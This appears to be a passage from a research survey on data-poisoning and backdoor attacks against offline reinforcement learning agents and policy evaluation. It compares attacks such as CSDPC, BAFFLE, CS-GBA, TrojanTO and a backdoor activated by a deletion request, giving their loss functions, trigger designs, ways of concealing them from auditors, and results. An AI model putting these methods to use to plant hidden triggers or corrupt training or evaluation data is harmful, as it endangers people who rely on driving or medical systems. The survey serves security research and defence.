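*Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports some of the largest performance losses from the smallest changes to the data. Its attack, CSDPC, is designed to reduce coverage. The paper extends the coverage constant from single steps to sequences. If a policy is at most $C$ times as likely as the data to take any recorded action, a sequence of $l$ steps can be up to $C^l$ times as likely under the policy as in the data. For example, this factor is 32 when $C = 2$ and $l = 5$. The paper's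 upper bound on the learner's value error grows by the same factor.

CSDPC groups similar states and actions, finds the short sequences that are rarest in the data and alters them slightly to resemble common ones. In driving data, for example, turns may be rare and straight stretches common. A larger upper bound allows larger errors but does not prove that they occur, so the evidence for the attack comes from its experiments. The table gives average returns for CQL, BCQ, behaviour cloning and BEAR, another algorithm that restricts the agent to well-supported actions. CSDPC altered 1% of the records and changed no entry in a state or action by more than 5% of the largest entry.

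| Task | Average clean return | After grouping by raw data | After grouping by learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2203 | 285 (−87%) | 161 (−92%) |
| Hopper | 2613 | 315 (−89%) | 199 (−93%) |
| HalfCheetah | 4456 | 641 (−86%) | 527 (−88%) |
| Simulated lane driving | 283 | 92 (−68%) | 46 (−85%) |

Performance falls by an average of 83% when the attacker groups the raw records, and by 90% when the attacker first trains an agent and groups the records by the features the agent has learned. Letting the attacker alter more records or make larger changes has little further effect. For CQL on Walker2d, a fivefold increase in either limit raises the drop from 86% to 90%.

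Lost coverage explains only part of the damage, since deleting the rare sequences did less harm than altering them. The paper's explanation is that the alterations also distort common behaviour. Sequences do seem to matter, however, since a version of CQL that learns from five steps at a time lost 91%, compared with 86% for the ordinary version.

#### Spending more on influential records

Qiu and colleagues choose records by their temporal-difference error instead of their rarity. Let $\delta_i$ be the temporal-difference error of record $i$ and $\epsilon_i$ the size of the attacker's change to it. The attacker maximises $\sum_i |\delta_i|\,\epsilon_i$ while keeping $\sum_i \epsilon_i^2$ within a total budget $C$. The solution is

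$$\epsilon_i = |\delta_i| \sqrt{\frac{C}{\sum_j \delta_j^2}},$$

so each change is proportional to the record's error. Suppose four records have errors of 4, 2, 1 and 0, and the budget is 21. The best changes are 4, 2, 1 and 0, which give a total of 21. Equal changes to all four records would give 16.0, and equal changes to the top two would give 19.4.

The argument for this objective comes from influence functions, which estimate how much a trained model would change if one record counted slightly more. For a Q function, this influence is proportional to the record's temporal-difference error multiplied by other quantities that take a lot of computation. Qiu and colleagues leave those quantities out, so their solution maximises only a proxy for damage.

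Their published results cover only Walker2d, with four victims and five random seeds. The table shows the setting with the fewest and largest changes, where 1% of the records receive changes of size 0.5. All the attacks except random noise push each record in a direction that increases its error. "Equal changes" means the attacker selects the records with the highest errors but changes each by the same amount.

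| Victim | Clean return | Random noise | Random records | Equal changes | Proportional changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3718 | 3152 | 2129 | 929 | 681 |
| BCQ | 2984 | 2751 | 1653 | 652 | 522 |
| BEAR | 2763 | 2526 | 1524 | 565 | 411 |
| IQL | 1779 | 1746 | 1587 | 1291 | 1197 |

For CQL, most of the damage comes from choosing a harmful direction and the right records. Proportional changes raise the loss only from 75% to 82%. They did more damage than equal changes in 27 of 28 configurations, although Qiu and colleagues write that they did so in all of them. In the exception, where changes of size 0.33 were made to 1.5% of the records, equal changes reduced CQL's return to 859, while proportional changes reduced it to 924. For IQL, choosing records by their errors didn't always increase the damage. In the three settings with the most widely spread changes, equal changes to high-error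 records did less damage than similar changes to random ones.

Qiu and colleagues' IQL agent lost only a third of its return, perhaps because IQL never evaluates unrecorded actions, which gives false values fewer ways to spread. But the smaller loss may simply reflect a low starting point, since the agent's clean return was less than half of CQL's. The gap was smaller in Li and colleagues' experiments on Walker2d, where IQL scored 78.4 and CQL 81.4 on medium data, and 57.7 and 74.1 on medium-replay. Qiu and colleagues' IQL agent still had a higher return after the attack than their poisoned CQL agent.

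#### Falsifying what follows

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* applies the same goal to an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. The attacker alters only the recorded next states in the data that updates this model, and minimises

$$J(\pi_M) + \lambda\, L(M),$$

where $M$ is the poisoned model, $\pi_M$ is the policy that looks best according to it, $J$ is that policy's true return and $L(M)$ measures how far the model departs from reality. A larger $\lambda$ makes the attack harder to notice but less damaging. Knowing a bad policy is not enough for this attacker, because there may be no nearly accurate model that makes the policy look best. In the main experiments, the attacker knows the victim's model in full, including its parameters before the update. The attack substantially reduced performance on a range of simulated control tasks.

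### Two conflicting results for CQL

CSDPC reduced CQL's return on Walker2d by 86% with changes of at most 5%. CQL lost only 27.6% of its return on the same task when Qiu and colleagues spread their changes most thinly, with a size setting of 0.05.

| | CSDPC | Proportional changes, spread thinly |
|---|---|---|
| Clean return | 3132 | 3718 |
| Return after the attack | 438 | 2693 |
| Share of records changed | 1% | 10% |
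| Limit on the changes | 5% of the largest entry in each state or action | A total equivalent to 0.05 per changed record |
| Choice of records | Rare five-step sequences | High temporal-difference error |
| Dataset | Medium | Medium or medium-replay (not specified) |
| Random seeds | One listed | Five |

CSDPC did three times the damage with a tenth of the records, but its 5% limit probably allows larger changes than Qiu and colleagues' limit of 0.05. CSDPC's limit is relative to the largest entry in a state. If that entry is a velocity of 10, CSDPC may change every entry in the state by up to 0.5, including joint angles that are themselves smaller than that. Qiu and colleagues' formulas limit the absolute size of a change. When they made changes of 0.5 in 1% of the records, the loss was 81.7%, close to CSDPC's 86%. Much of the conflict may therefore come from units, although neither paper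 describes how its data were scaled in enough detail to confirm this.

The thinly spread setting also has a tenth of the budget under Qiu and colleagues' own theory, which limits the sum of the squared changes. Averaged over all records in the dataset, that sum is $0.01 \times 0.5^2 = 0.0025$ in the concentrated setting and $0.1 \times 0.05^2 = 0.00025$ in the thin one. Their experiments instead keep the share of records changed multiplied by the size of the changes at about 0.005. An equal budget under the theory would allow changes of about 0.16 to 10% of the records. The fall in damage from 81.7% to 27.6% therefore does not show how much concentration helps at a fixed budget.

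Rare sequences may also be better targets than records with high errors, but neither study compares the two attacks directly. The strongest baseline in Qiu and colleagues' experiments is an earlier attack by some of CSDPC's developers, and it also selects records by temporal-difference error.

CSDPC's figures may be unreliable. On clean Hopper data, its behaviour-cloning agent earned 3450 and its CQL agent 3158, while on Walker2d they earned 744 and 3132. Li and colleagues, who averaged over ten seeds on the same kind of data, found that CQL did better in both environments, scoring 85.0 against behaviour cloning's 53.3 on Hopper and 81.4 against 68.1 on Walker2d. CSDPC lists only one seed, so chance could have affected both its clean and its poisoned returns. Its appendix also gives CQL's loss on Walker2d as 96% in one comparison, which does not match its main results at a poisoning rate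 of either 1% or 5%.

The losses for behaviour cloning are the hardest to explain, since 99% of the records it imitated were unchanged. In Hopper and Walker2d, a small error at a critical moment can make the robot fall and end the episode, and Levine and colleagues' bound allows for such errors building up over an episode. Early endings cannot explain the 87% loss in HalfCheetah, where episodes always run to full length.

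Both studies support the claim that an attacker can remove most of CQL's return by altering about 1% of the records. The stronger claim, that very small changes to those records are enough, depends mainly on CSDPC. To test it, researchers would need to run both attacks on the same dataset, measure the changes in the same units and use several seeds.

### Lost return and harm

All of these experiments measure the attacker's success by lost return. In *RAT*, Bai, Liu and colleagues argue that this measure is too general for safety. Their example is a robot that collects coins near a bomb. An attack designed to lower return keeps the robot away from the coins, but an attacker who wants to cause damage would steer it into the bomb. If there are 100 coins worth one point each, an attack that makes the robot miss 80 of them lowers its return by 80%. An attack that lets it collect 95 and then drives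 it into the bomb lowers its return by only 5%, although hitting the bomb is clearly worse.

Bai and colleagues study attacks on the observations of agents that have finished training. In eight simulated manipulation tests, their attack steered the victim into the behaviour the attacker chose in between 72.5% and 99% of trials on average. The experiments do not show that poisoning offline data can do this, and the best evidence that it can is still the theory of target policies and its small experiments.

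The fault may lie with the reward rather than with return, since a 1,000-point penalty for hitting the bomb would make the return reflect the harm. Such penalties work for dangers that the designers foresaw and could quantify, but the benchmark rewards are much narrower. HalfCheetah's reward is forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, so damage to the robot or its surroundings counts only if it slows the robot down.

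A lower return can also accompany safer behaviour. With negated rewards, ATAC's score on the Walker2d medium data fell from 86.8 to 72.7, but the robot stayed upright for an average of 1,000 steps instead of 977. On Hopper medium-expert, the score fell from 104.2 to 90.4, while the average time upright rose from 930 steps to 998. Both results would count as modest successes for an attacker under the usual measure, which is the drop in return.

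Rare disasters can also have little effect on average return. The CSDPC paper averages return over 50 test episodes. If an agent behaved normally in 49 of them and crashed at the start of the other, earning nothing, its average return would fall by only 2%.

Lost return is a reasonable measure of how much less useful an agent has become, and a useless agent can be harmful where people depend on it. But anyone who can test the agent in a simulator can easily spot an 86% loss of return, and in that case the attack mainly wastes the victim's training run. A victim without a simulator may not notice the loss until the agent is in use.

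## Benchmark experiments on failures set off by a trigger

An agent with a backdoor can pass a test in a simulator, unlike an agent that has lost most of its return. The attacker therefore needs the same poisoned dataset to produce both a high return without the trigger and a bad outcome with it.

### Two demands on one policy

In Gong and colleagues' loss for BAFFLE, the first sum keeps the victim's policy $\pi'$ close to a normal policy $\pi_n$ on ordinary observations $s$, and the second pulls it towards a return-minimising policy $\pi_w$ on triggered observations $s+\delta$. Because $\pi_w$ responds to the underlying state $s$, the agent has to detect the trigger and still respond to its actual state, such as the position of its legs.

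The two demands need not conflict if the victim stores a separate value for every state. Adding a lamp to the two-state world gives four states, A or B with the lamp on or off. "Stay when the lamp is off and move when it is on" is then an ordinary target policy, and Ma and colleagues proved that an attacker can force any target policy on such a victim. The attacker would only have to make sure the data includes every action with the lamp on.

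A neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs because it has no separate entry for each state. In HalfCheetah, BAFFLE's trigger changes three of the 17 numbers that the agent observes. Training has to make the network react strongly to those three numbers, which can also disturb its actions in ordinary states. Following the backdoor conflicts directly with keeping the ordinary return high if the trigger sometimes occurs by chance. Suppose the lamp lights up by itself in 5% of steps. An agent that follows the backdoor perfectly moves in those steps and earns nothing, so its ordinary return falls from 10 to 9.5.

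As Gong and colleagues raised the poisoning rate from 10% to 40%, the agents tended to do worse when the trigger was absent. A shortage of clean records explains little of this decline, because adding the false records to the full clean dataset gave almost the same results as replacing clean records with them, with an average difference of 0.9%.

### Choosing when an agent fails, and how

Gong and colleagues call their attack untargeted because the trigger does not lead to one specific outcome. The attacker decides when the agent fails, but how it fails depends on the task and the state. A return-minimising policy makes the HalfCheetah robot run backwards and a car leave its lane as fast as possible.

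Other backdoors demand one particular action. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanTO*, call these action-level backdoors and describe BAFFLE's kind as policy-level. With a target action $a^\dagger$, their loss is essentially

$$\sum_s \big\|\pi'(s+\delta) - a^\dagger\big\| \;+\; \lambda \sum_s \big\|\pi'(s) - \pi_n(s)\big\|,$$

where the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about normal behaviour. One of their examples is a car that makes a sharp turn at a crowded junction. A single action at the right moment can cause a disaster, and an attacker who can present the trigger repeatedly could also combine several harmless-looking actions into a detour.

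Researchers judge policy-level backdoors by lost return and action-level backdoors by how often the agent produces the target action. The same attack can score well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a robot's return drops sharply when the trigger makes it fall over, but the attack fails at the action level if the joints did not move in the prescribed way.

### BAFFLE on nine algorithms

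The attacker needs examples of very bad actions to teach the victim, but the dataset may contain few of them because reasonable policies usually collect such data. Gong and colleagues therefore train a second agent on the same data to minimise return. They then create false records that combine triggered observations with this agent's actions and fairly high rewards. Giving good actions low rewards instead would make the victim avoid them without teaching it a harmful alternative.

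This approach gets around two protections against false rewards, pessimism and behaviour cloning. Pessimism is less of an obstacle because the false records provide support for the bad actions, and behaviour cloning copies those actions whatever their rewards.

Gong and colleagues tested their attack on three simulated robot tasks, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and on Carla-Lane, in which an agent uses camera images to keep a simulated car in its lane. The trigger was a set of three velocity readings for the robots and a small white patch in the image for the car. They attacked nine algorithms, the five standard ones plus BEAR, AWAC, PLAS-P and an offline version of SAC. With 10% of the data modified, performance without the trigger fell by 3.4% on average. The largest drop was about 35%, for BEAR in Hopper.

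The table gives average losses over the nine victims. The last four columns compare each poisoned agent's return with and without the trigger.

| Task | Ordinary loss | One 5-step trigger | One 20-step trigger | Trigger at every 50th step | Trigger at every 10th step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 9.6% | 44.2% | 63.2% | 28.3% | 45.8% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.3% | 10.5% | 53.9% | 12.9% | 36.2% |
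| Walker2d | 3.0% | 26.0% | 64.7% | 14.9% | 59.9% |
| Carla-Lane | 0.7% | 22.4% | 47.4% | 5.2% | 20.1% |

The triggers did little harm to agents trained on clean data. When Gong and colleagues showed the triggers at every 20th step, these agents' return fell by 3.3%, compared with 27.4% for poisoned agents.

#### One long trigger or many brief ones

A full episode in the robot tasks lasts 1,000 steps, so a trigger at every 50th step appears 20 times. One uninterrupted 20-step trigger covers the same number of steps but did two to four times as much damage. Carla-Lane episodes last about 200 steps, so a trigger at every tenth step also appears about 20 times, and the uninterrupted trigger did more than twice as much damage.

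A likely reason is that an agent can recover from one bad action more easily than from 20 in a row. In HalfCheetah, the poisoned agents scored an average of 3,847 without the trigger, or about 77 for every 20 steps. The 20-step trigger lowered their score by about 2,240. Most of the loss must therefore have come after the trigger disappeared, presumably because the robot was left in a position from which it could not resume running.

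#### What the averages include

The percentages depend on the scale that Gong and colleagues use:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{R_{\text{normal}} - R_{\text{triggered}}}{R_{\text{normal}} - R_{\text{worst}}},$$

where $R_{\text{worst}}$ is the return of the worst agent trained to fail. For BCQ in Hopper, the return fell from 3,331 to 1,552 and the worst return was 252, so the loss is 57.8%. The scale works well for a good agent, but it exaggerates small changes in a bad one. In Carla-Lane, offline SAC had a return of −16 before the trigger appeared and −135 afterwards. This counts as a loss of 94%, although the agent could hardly drive in the first place.

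Only three of the nine Carla-Lane agents had ordinary returns of 400 or more, close to the best clean agent's 440. They lost 35.5% (behaviour cloning), 36.1% (CQL) and 9.1% (IQL) of their return, an average of 27%. The published average of 47.4% therefore overstates the danger for a driving agent that somebody might use. In Hopper, by contrast, the failed agent lowers the average. Offline SAC lost only 0.4% because it had little return to lose, and without it the average loss would be about 71% instead of 63.2%.

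The 20-step trigger affected every algorithm, with average losses across the four tasks ranging from 44.0% for offline SAC to 65.3% for PLAS-P. Among the standard algorithms, CQL lost the least, at 49.5%, and behaviour cloning lost 59.9%.

#### Fine-tuning on clean data

Gong and colleagues tested whether a developer could remove a backdoor by training the agent further on clean records. They used the records that the false ones had replaced, and a tenth of the original amount of training. With a trigger at every 20th step, performance rose by 3.4% in Hopper, 8.1% in HalfCheetah and 1.2% in Carla-Lane, and fell by 0.9% in Walker2d.

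The recovery may have been small because the clean records rarely contain the trigger. Further training would then reinforce good behaviour in ordinary states but do little to change the network's response to triggered ones. Standard detection methods also missed most of the poisoned records.

### Fewer false records, chosen more carefully

Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, reduce the share of modified data to 5%. They describe normal performance and attack effectiveness as "two conflicting requirements" and change the second half of the loss. In place of the return-minimising policy, they use an adversarial action $a^\dagger(s)$ chosen separately for each state:

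$$\sum_s \text{Dist}\big[\pi'(s+\delta),\, a^\dagger(s)\big].$$

CS-GBA chooses an action that has a low estimated value but is close to the recorded one, so a pessimistic algorithm is less likely to reject it. The action varies with the state and only has to be bad, so the goal is still to degrade performance rather than to cause one fixed behaviour. Like Qiu and colleagues' attack without a trigger, CS-GBA concentrates on records with high temporal-difference errors.

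The table shows Zhao and colleagues' results for CQL. They ran BAFFLE themselves at its usual 10%.

| Task | Attack | No trigger | Every 10th step | Every 50th step | One 20-step trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | BAFFLE | 3402 | 1336 | 3345 | 2175 |
| Walker2d | CS-GBA | 3430 | 452 | 3176 | 1791 |
| HalfCheetah | BAFFLE | 4695 | 2944 | 4338 | 4576 |
| HalfCheetah | CS-GBA | 4726 | 2873 | 4266 | 4371 |
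| Hopper | BAFFLE | 951 | 29 | 1020 | 786 |
| Hopper | CS-GBA | 1941 | 33 | 1930 | 1256 |

CS-GBA has its clearest advantage in Walker2d, where frequent triggers cut the return by 87%, compared with 61% for BAFFLE. In Hopper, both attacks reduced the triggered return to almost nothing, but BAFFLE also halved the return without the trigger, which would reveal the attack. With a trigger at every 50th step, CS-GBA barely reduced the return in Hopper and reduced it by less than 10% in the other two tasks.

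Carefully choosing which records to poison helps the attacker much more when triggers are frequent. With a trigger at every tenth step in Walker2d, CQL's return was 2,972 when Zhao and colleagues poisoned a random 5% of the records and 452 when they chose the 5% carefully. With one 20-step trigger, the two methods did about equally well, with returns of 1,803 for random records and 1,791 for chosen ones.

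The experiments also show that strengthening the attack can reduce the ordinary return, which the attacker wants to preserve. In Walker2d, raising the share of modified data from 5% to 10% reduced the return under frequent triggers from 452 to 213, but it also reduced the ordinary return from 3,430 to 2,382. In Hopper, the ordinary return fell from 1,941 to 937, while HalfCheetah was barely affected. The choice of trigger also affects the ordinary return. BAFFLE uses typical sensor values, whereas CS-GBA uses a rare but valid value that does not fit the other readings. Replacing the rare trigger with a typical one reduced the ordinary return in Hopper to 978, probably because the agent mistook normal states for triggered ones.

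#### A conflict over long triggers

Zhao and colleagues reran BAFFLE but did not reproduce one of its main results. Gong and colleagues found that a 20-step trigger reduced CQL's return in HalfCheetah from 4,700 to 1,710. With the same type of dataset, Zhao and colleagues measured a fall from 4,695 to 4,576. The results for IQL and BCQ differ in the same way. With a trigger at every tenth step, CQL's returns in the two studies are close, at 3,048 and 2,944.

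In Zhao and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiments, 20 brief triggers did slightly more damage than one long trigger for all three victims and both attacks. The outcome may depend on whether 20 bad steps are enough to overturn the robot. If they are, it gets little reward for the rest of the episode; otherwise, it soon runs normally again. Small differences in the learned bad behaviour could determine which happens. The advantage of a long trigger is therefore less general than the original experiments suggest.

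### Other vehicles as the trigger

A white patch in a camera image is a convenient trigger for an experiment, but on a road its appearance would change with distance, angle and light. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) instead use the movements of other vehicles. In one version, two cars pass the victim's car at the same time, one on each side. The researchers use temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "this car enters that area between these two times", to define exactly which movements count as the trigger.

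The objective changes in two ways. The agent has to perform a fixed action, either a sudden left turn or sudden braking, so this is an action-level backdoor. It also has to ignore near misses, such as one car passing instead of two. In the notation used above, this adds a third term,

$$\sum_s \text{Dist}\big[\pi'(s+\delta'),\, \pi_n(s+\delta')\big],$$

where $\delta'$ is a movement that resembles the trigger.

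Chen and colleagues attacked five driving agents in the MetaDrive simulator, with a poisoning rate of 10%. The table shows results on the easiest of three maps, where the target action was a left turn. BC-safe is behaviour cloning restricted to episodes that appear safe. COptiDICE and CDT are algorithms designed to respect safety limits, and CDT is a version of the Decision Transformer. A trip fails if the car does not reach its destination safely.

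| Victim | Clean agent's return | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, with trigger | Failed trips without and with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 210.5 | 95.3 | 49.7 | 33%, 90% |
| BC-safe | 215.6 | 97.5 | 50.8 | 35%, 92% |
| BCQ | 391.3 | 391.3 | 132.5 | 0%, 69% |
| COptiDICE | 388.1 | 368.3 | 8.2 | 0%, 100% |
| CDT | 290.5 | 292.4 | 144.7 | 15%, 73% |

The attack met both requirements against COptiDICE, BCQ and CDT. The two cloning agents failed far more often with the trigger, but they lost more than half their ordinary return, so a developer would probably notice a problem. On the hardest map, the backdoor had no clear effect on ordinary behaviour cloning, which failed on 35% of trips without the trigger and 31% with it. Restricting the data to safe episodes did not protect BC-safe, because the false episodes had low recorded costs and passed the filter.

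Agents trained without near-miss examples failed on 78% to 100% of trips in which something similar to the trigger happened, compared with at most 13% for agents trained with them. But the attacker has to supply as many near-miss episodes as triggered ones, so the attack needs more added data than the 10% of triggered episodes alone.

The attacker could not control the trigger precisely. Chen and colleagues tried to create a backdoor that would respond only to cars passing at 60 miles per hour, but speeds from 25 to 80 also set it off. They also found that the simultaneous pass made up 0.13% of passing events in recordings of real traffic, and they take this as evidence that it is rare. That is still about one in 770, so a car in busy traffic could set off the backdoor without any attacker nearby.

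The target action affects how easily a developer can weaken the backdoor. On the easiest map, smoothing the recorded actions over time before training reduced failures caused by sudden braking from 100% to 21% of trips. Failures caused by the left turn stayed at 100%.

The clean returns for the "medium" and "hard" maps are swapped between the published tables. For those two maps, the results for a trigger with one passing car are also identical to the two-car results, even though the target actions differ. This looks like a copying error, so the results for the easiest map are safer to rely on.

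### A backdoor activated by a deletion request

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UBA-ORL*, add a condition about time. The trigger should have little effect when training ends and a large effect after the data owner has honoured a request to delete some of the records. They measure the effect as

$$\text{PD} = \frac{R - R^{\delta}}{|R|},$$

where $R$ is the agent's return without the trigger and $R^{\delta}$ is its return with it. The attacker wants PD to stay below whatever level an auditor would tolerate before the deletion and to be as high as possible afterwards.

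The attacker contributes two groups of false episodes that share a trigger and have equally high rewards. One group shows bad actions, as in BAFFLE, and the other keeps the original good actions. Training on both weakens the victim's response to the trigger because the two groups conflict. The attacker then asks for the second group to be deleted, which leaves only the false episodes with bad actions. Removing the influence of deleted data from a trained model is usually called "unlearning". In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues do this exactly, by retraining the victim from scratch without the deleted episodes.

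The table gives the returns for a trigger that lasts up to ten steps.

| Task and victim | Before: no trigger | Before: trigger | After: no trigger | After: trigger | PD before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3+BC | 3646 | 3473 | 3637 | 2703 | 5%, 26% |
| Hopper, BCQ | 3443 | 2780 | 3595 | 1969 | 19%, 45% |
| Hopper, IQL | 3600 | 2664 | 2825 | 1715 | 26%, 39% |
| Walker2d, TD3+BC | 3272 | 3141 | 3116 | 2330 | 4%, 25% |
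| Walker2d, BCQ | 1716 | 1822 | 2654 | 1777 | −6%, 33% |
| Walker2d, IQL | 1712 | 1494 | 1438 | 974 | 13%, 32% |

The average PD rose from 10% to 33%. TD3+BC fits the intended pattern best. Its ordinary return hardly changed, while its triggered return fell by about 800 points in both tasks. The result for BCQ in Walker2d is less convincing, since the triggered return barely moved and PD rose mainly because the agent performed much better without the trigger after retraining. For IQL in Hopper, the trigger already caused a 26% loss before the deletion, which Wang and colleagues count as a failure of concealment for any auditor with a stricter limit.

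For comparison, Wang and colleagues deleted the same number of clean episodes. The trigger then lowered TD3+BC's score in Hopper by 244 points, compared with 934 after the attacker's deletion. The attacker's deletion produced the larger loss in all six cases, so retraining alone does not explain the results.

Data owners may prefer to adjust the trained model, which is faster than retraining from scratch. Wang and colleagues tried one such method, TrajDeleter, on three of the six cases. PD rose by 14 to 36 percentage points, 69% to 91% of the increase after full retraining.

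A BAFFLE agent already behaves normally in tests without the trigger, so suppressing its response to the trigger before deletion adds protection only if an auditor tries the trigger or examines the model for signs of one. This concealment also requires a data owner who lets a contributor delete one batch but keeps the contributor's other batch. Wang and colleagues chose the amount of false data separately for each case, up to 15% of the dataset, and trained the attacker's failing agent with the victim's algorithm. An attacker who did not know the algorithm might do worse.

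### Models that predict actions from sequences

Most of the models attacked above learn which actions lead to high rewards. Trajectory-optimisation models, such as the Decision Transformer, instead learn to predict the recorded actions. Dai and colleagues argue that backdoors based on false rewards are therefore largely ineffective against them.

To test this, they varied the reward attached to the target action while implanting a backdoor. Neither the attack's success rate nor the model's normal performance changed much. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that a Decision Transformer kept its score in Walker2d even when every reward had the wrong sign.

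Dai and colleagues then tested BAFFLE on the Decision Transformer and two related models in six D4RL tasks. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent produced one of three target actions, with every component within a fixed tolerance. BAFFLE succeeded in 36.9% of trials on average, and the models kept 79% of their normal performance. In Walker2d, the average success rate against the Decision Transformer was 32.8%, but a combined score for success and normal performance was zero. That score is computed separately for each run and is zero if either part is zero, so no run achieved both attack success and normal performance.

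BAFFLE is designed to lower return rather than to produce an exact action, which weakens these results as evidence against dataset poisoning. In a test that measured return, a model poisoned with BAFFLE kept 75% of its normal performance without the trigger and 48% with a 20-step trigger, so the trigger removed about a third of the performance that remained after poisoning. The 25% loss without the trigger would make the attack easier to notice.

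The attack's success also depends heavily on the target action. Dai and colleagues used BAFFLE's method to poison 10% of the episodes in HalfCheetah and Walker2d. When the target action set every joint to its maximum, the attack succeeded in 99% to 100% of trials. With a randomly chosen target, it succeeded in 42% of trials in HalfCheetah and 24% in Walker2d. An extreme action may be easier to teach because a network can push its output to the limit without hitting an exact value in between.

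BAFFLE changes actions as well as rewards, so false rewards cannot fully explain its difficulties. Behaviour cloning also ignores rewards, yet it was among the more vulnerable methods in Gong and colleagues' experiments. CDT, the Decision Transformer variant in the driving study, failed on 73% of trips on the easiest map after ordinary dataset poisoning. The evidence suggests that changing rewards adds little against these models, but that false actions in the dataset can still create a backdoor.

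#### An attack after training

In Dai and colleagues' own attack, TrojanTO, the attacker changes the parameters of a model that somebody else has trained and passes it on, rather than poisoning a dataset. This could happen if a developer downloads a model from a public website or an employee has access to a company's model files. Because the attacker controls the additional training, they can adjust the trigger and the model together, which someone who only supplies data cannot do.

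TrojanTO produced the target action in 71.9% of trials on average, and the altered models kept 91.4% of their normal performance. It used ten episodes, which Dai and colleagues report as 0.3% of an average dataset. This figure is not comparable with BAFFLE's 10%, because TrojanTO's attacker can rewrite the model. The experiment does not show that ten false episodes among several thousand would create a backdoor during normal training.

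Fine-tuning worked much better against this attack than against BAFFLE. In HalfCheetah, further training on ten clean episodes, with a tenth of the original training steps, reduced the success rate to 4% and preserved most of the normal performance. The two studies differ in their models, attacks and measures, so they do not establish which backdoors fine-tuning can remove. The success rate also understates the backdoor's remaining effect. Dai and colleagues found that when the trigger appeared, the fine-tuned model's action was still close to the target, but no longer close enough to count as a success.

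## Experiments on false evaluations, delayed damage and poisoned preferences

Experiments on lost return and on backdoors judge an attack by running the trained agent in its true environment and adding up its rewards. Some attacks do not lower this total at the time it would be checked. An attacker can falsify the evaluation of a policy without changing the policy, or poison the data so that return falls only when the agent starts learning again in the real world. Return is also hard to measure for agents that learn from people's comparisons, such as language models, because their data contain no rewards.

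### Why medicine judges policies from old records

Doctors cannot try an untested treatment policy on patients to see how well it works, so researchers use off-policy evaluation to estimate its return from past patients' records. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* calls this step crucial in health care for avoiding a high risk of failure or harm.

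The estimates can be unreliable even when nobody has tampered with the data. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* evaluates an AI policy for dosing a sedative in intensive care. Fitted Q-evaluation, which learns a Q function for the policy being evaluated, gave the AI policy a value of 0.390 and the clinicians −0.051. Weighted importance sampling reversed the order, giving the AI policy −0.475 and the clinicians 0.283. Its weights were so uneven that the 2,531 admissions had an effective sample size of only 3.33, and the 95% confidence interval for the AI policy ran from −3.197 to 1.222. On patients from an external dataset, both methods gave the AI policy the higher value.

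If one admission carried 30% of the total weight, an attacker who raised its recorded return by 2 would raise the estimate by 0.6. That is most of the clinicians' 0.758 lead under weighted importance sampling.

### Maximising the error of an estimate

Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\Delta}\; \hat v(X+\Delta) - \hat v(X) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_i\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for every } i, \quad \text{at most } \alpha n \text{ of the } \delta_i \text{ nonzero.}$$

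Here $X$ is the part of the $n$ records that the attacker can alter, $\delta_i$ is the change to record $i$, and $\hat v$ is the estimated value of a fixed policy. An attacker who wants the policy to look worse reverses the sign of the objective. The attacker knows the data, the policy and the evaluation method. Lobo and colleagues consider this realistic in health care, where researchers often publish models so that others can vet them.

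This is still a two-level problem, but the inner level is the evaluator fitting a model to the data, not a victim learning a policy. In their HIV task, which has 50,000 records, an attacker who may alter 5% would have to compare every possible set of 2,500. Influence functions provide a shortcut. The influence $I_i$ is the rate at which the estimate changes as record $i$ changes. It includes the record's direct contribution to the estimate and its effect on the fitted model, which also changes how the estimate treats all the other records. For small changes,

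$$\hat v(X+\Delta) - \hat v(X) \approx \sum_i I_i \cdot \delta_i.$$

Under this approximation, the best attack changes the records with the largest influence, each as far as the budget allows. Suppose a record contains three measurements with influences of 3, −1 and 0.5. If the sum of the changes may not exceed 0.2, the attacker changes only the first measurement, by 0.2, and raises the estimate by 0.6. Because the approximation fails for large changes, Lobo and colleagues then search for a step size that moves the actual estimate in the desired direction. A better attack may exist, so the errors they find are a lower bound on the worst case.

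They tested five estimators:

- Bellman residual minimisation (BRM) fits a Q function for the policy and takes the policy's value from it.
- Per-decision importance sampling (PDIS) multiplies each reward by a weight that compares the probability of the actions so far under the two policies.
- Weighted importance sampling (WIS) weights whole episodes and divides by the sum of the weights.
- Consistent weighted per-decision importance sampling (CPDIS) weights individual rewards and divides by the sum of the weights at each step.
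- The weighted doubly robust estimator (WDR) combines importance weights with a fitted Q function.

The table shows 95% confidence intervals over ten runs for the error, as a percentage of the original estimate. All the data, including those for the two medical tasks, come from simulators. The attacker altered only the recorded states, lowering the estimate in the HIV and gridworld tasks and raising it in the cancer and Mountain Car tasks.

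| Task | BRM | WIS | PDIS | CPDIS | WDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer (chemotherapy) | 0.9–1.0 | 0.7 | 9.0–10.7 | 0.5–0.6 | 3.4–3.7 |
| HIV (choice of treatment) | 343–441 | 0–0.1 | 1.4–2.4 | 0.1–0.2 | 140–893 |
| Gridworld | 95–98 | 0 | 97–98 | 0 | 26–27 |
| Cartpole (balancing a pole) | 0 | 0.02–0.05 | 4.5–41 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Mountain Car (driving up a hill) | 0.05–0.07 | 100 | 98–100 | 47–99 | 0.02–0.03 |

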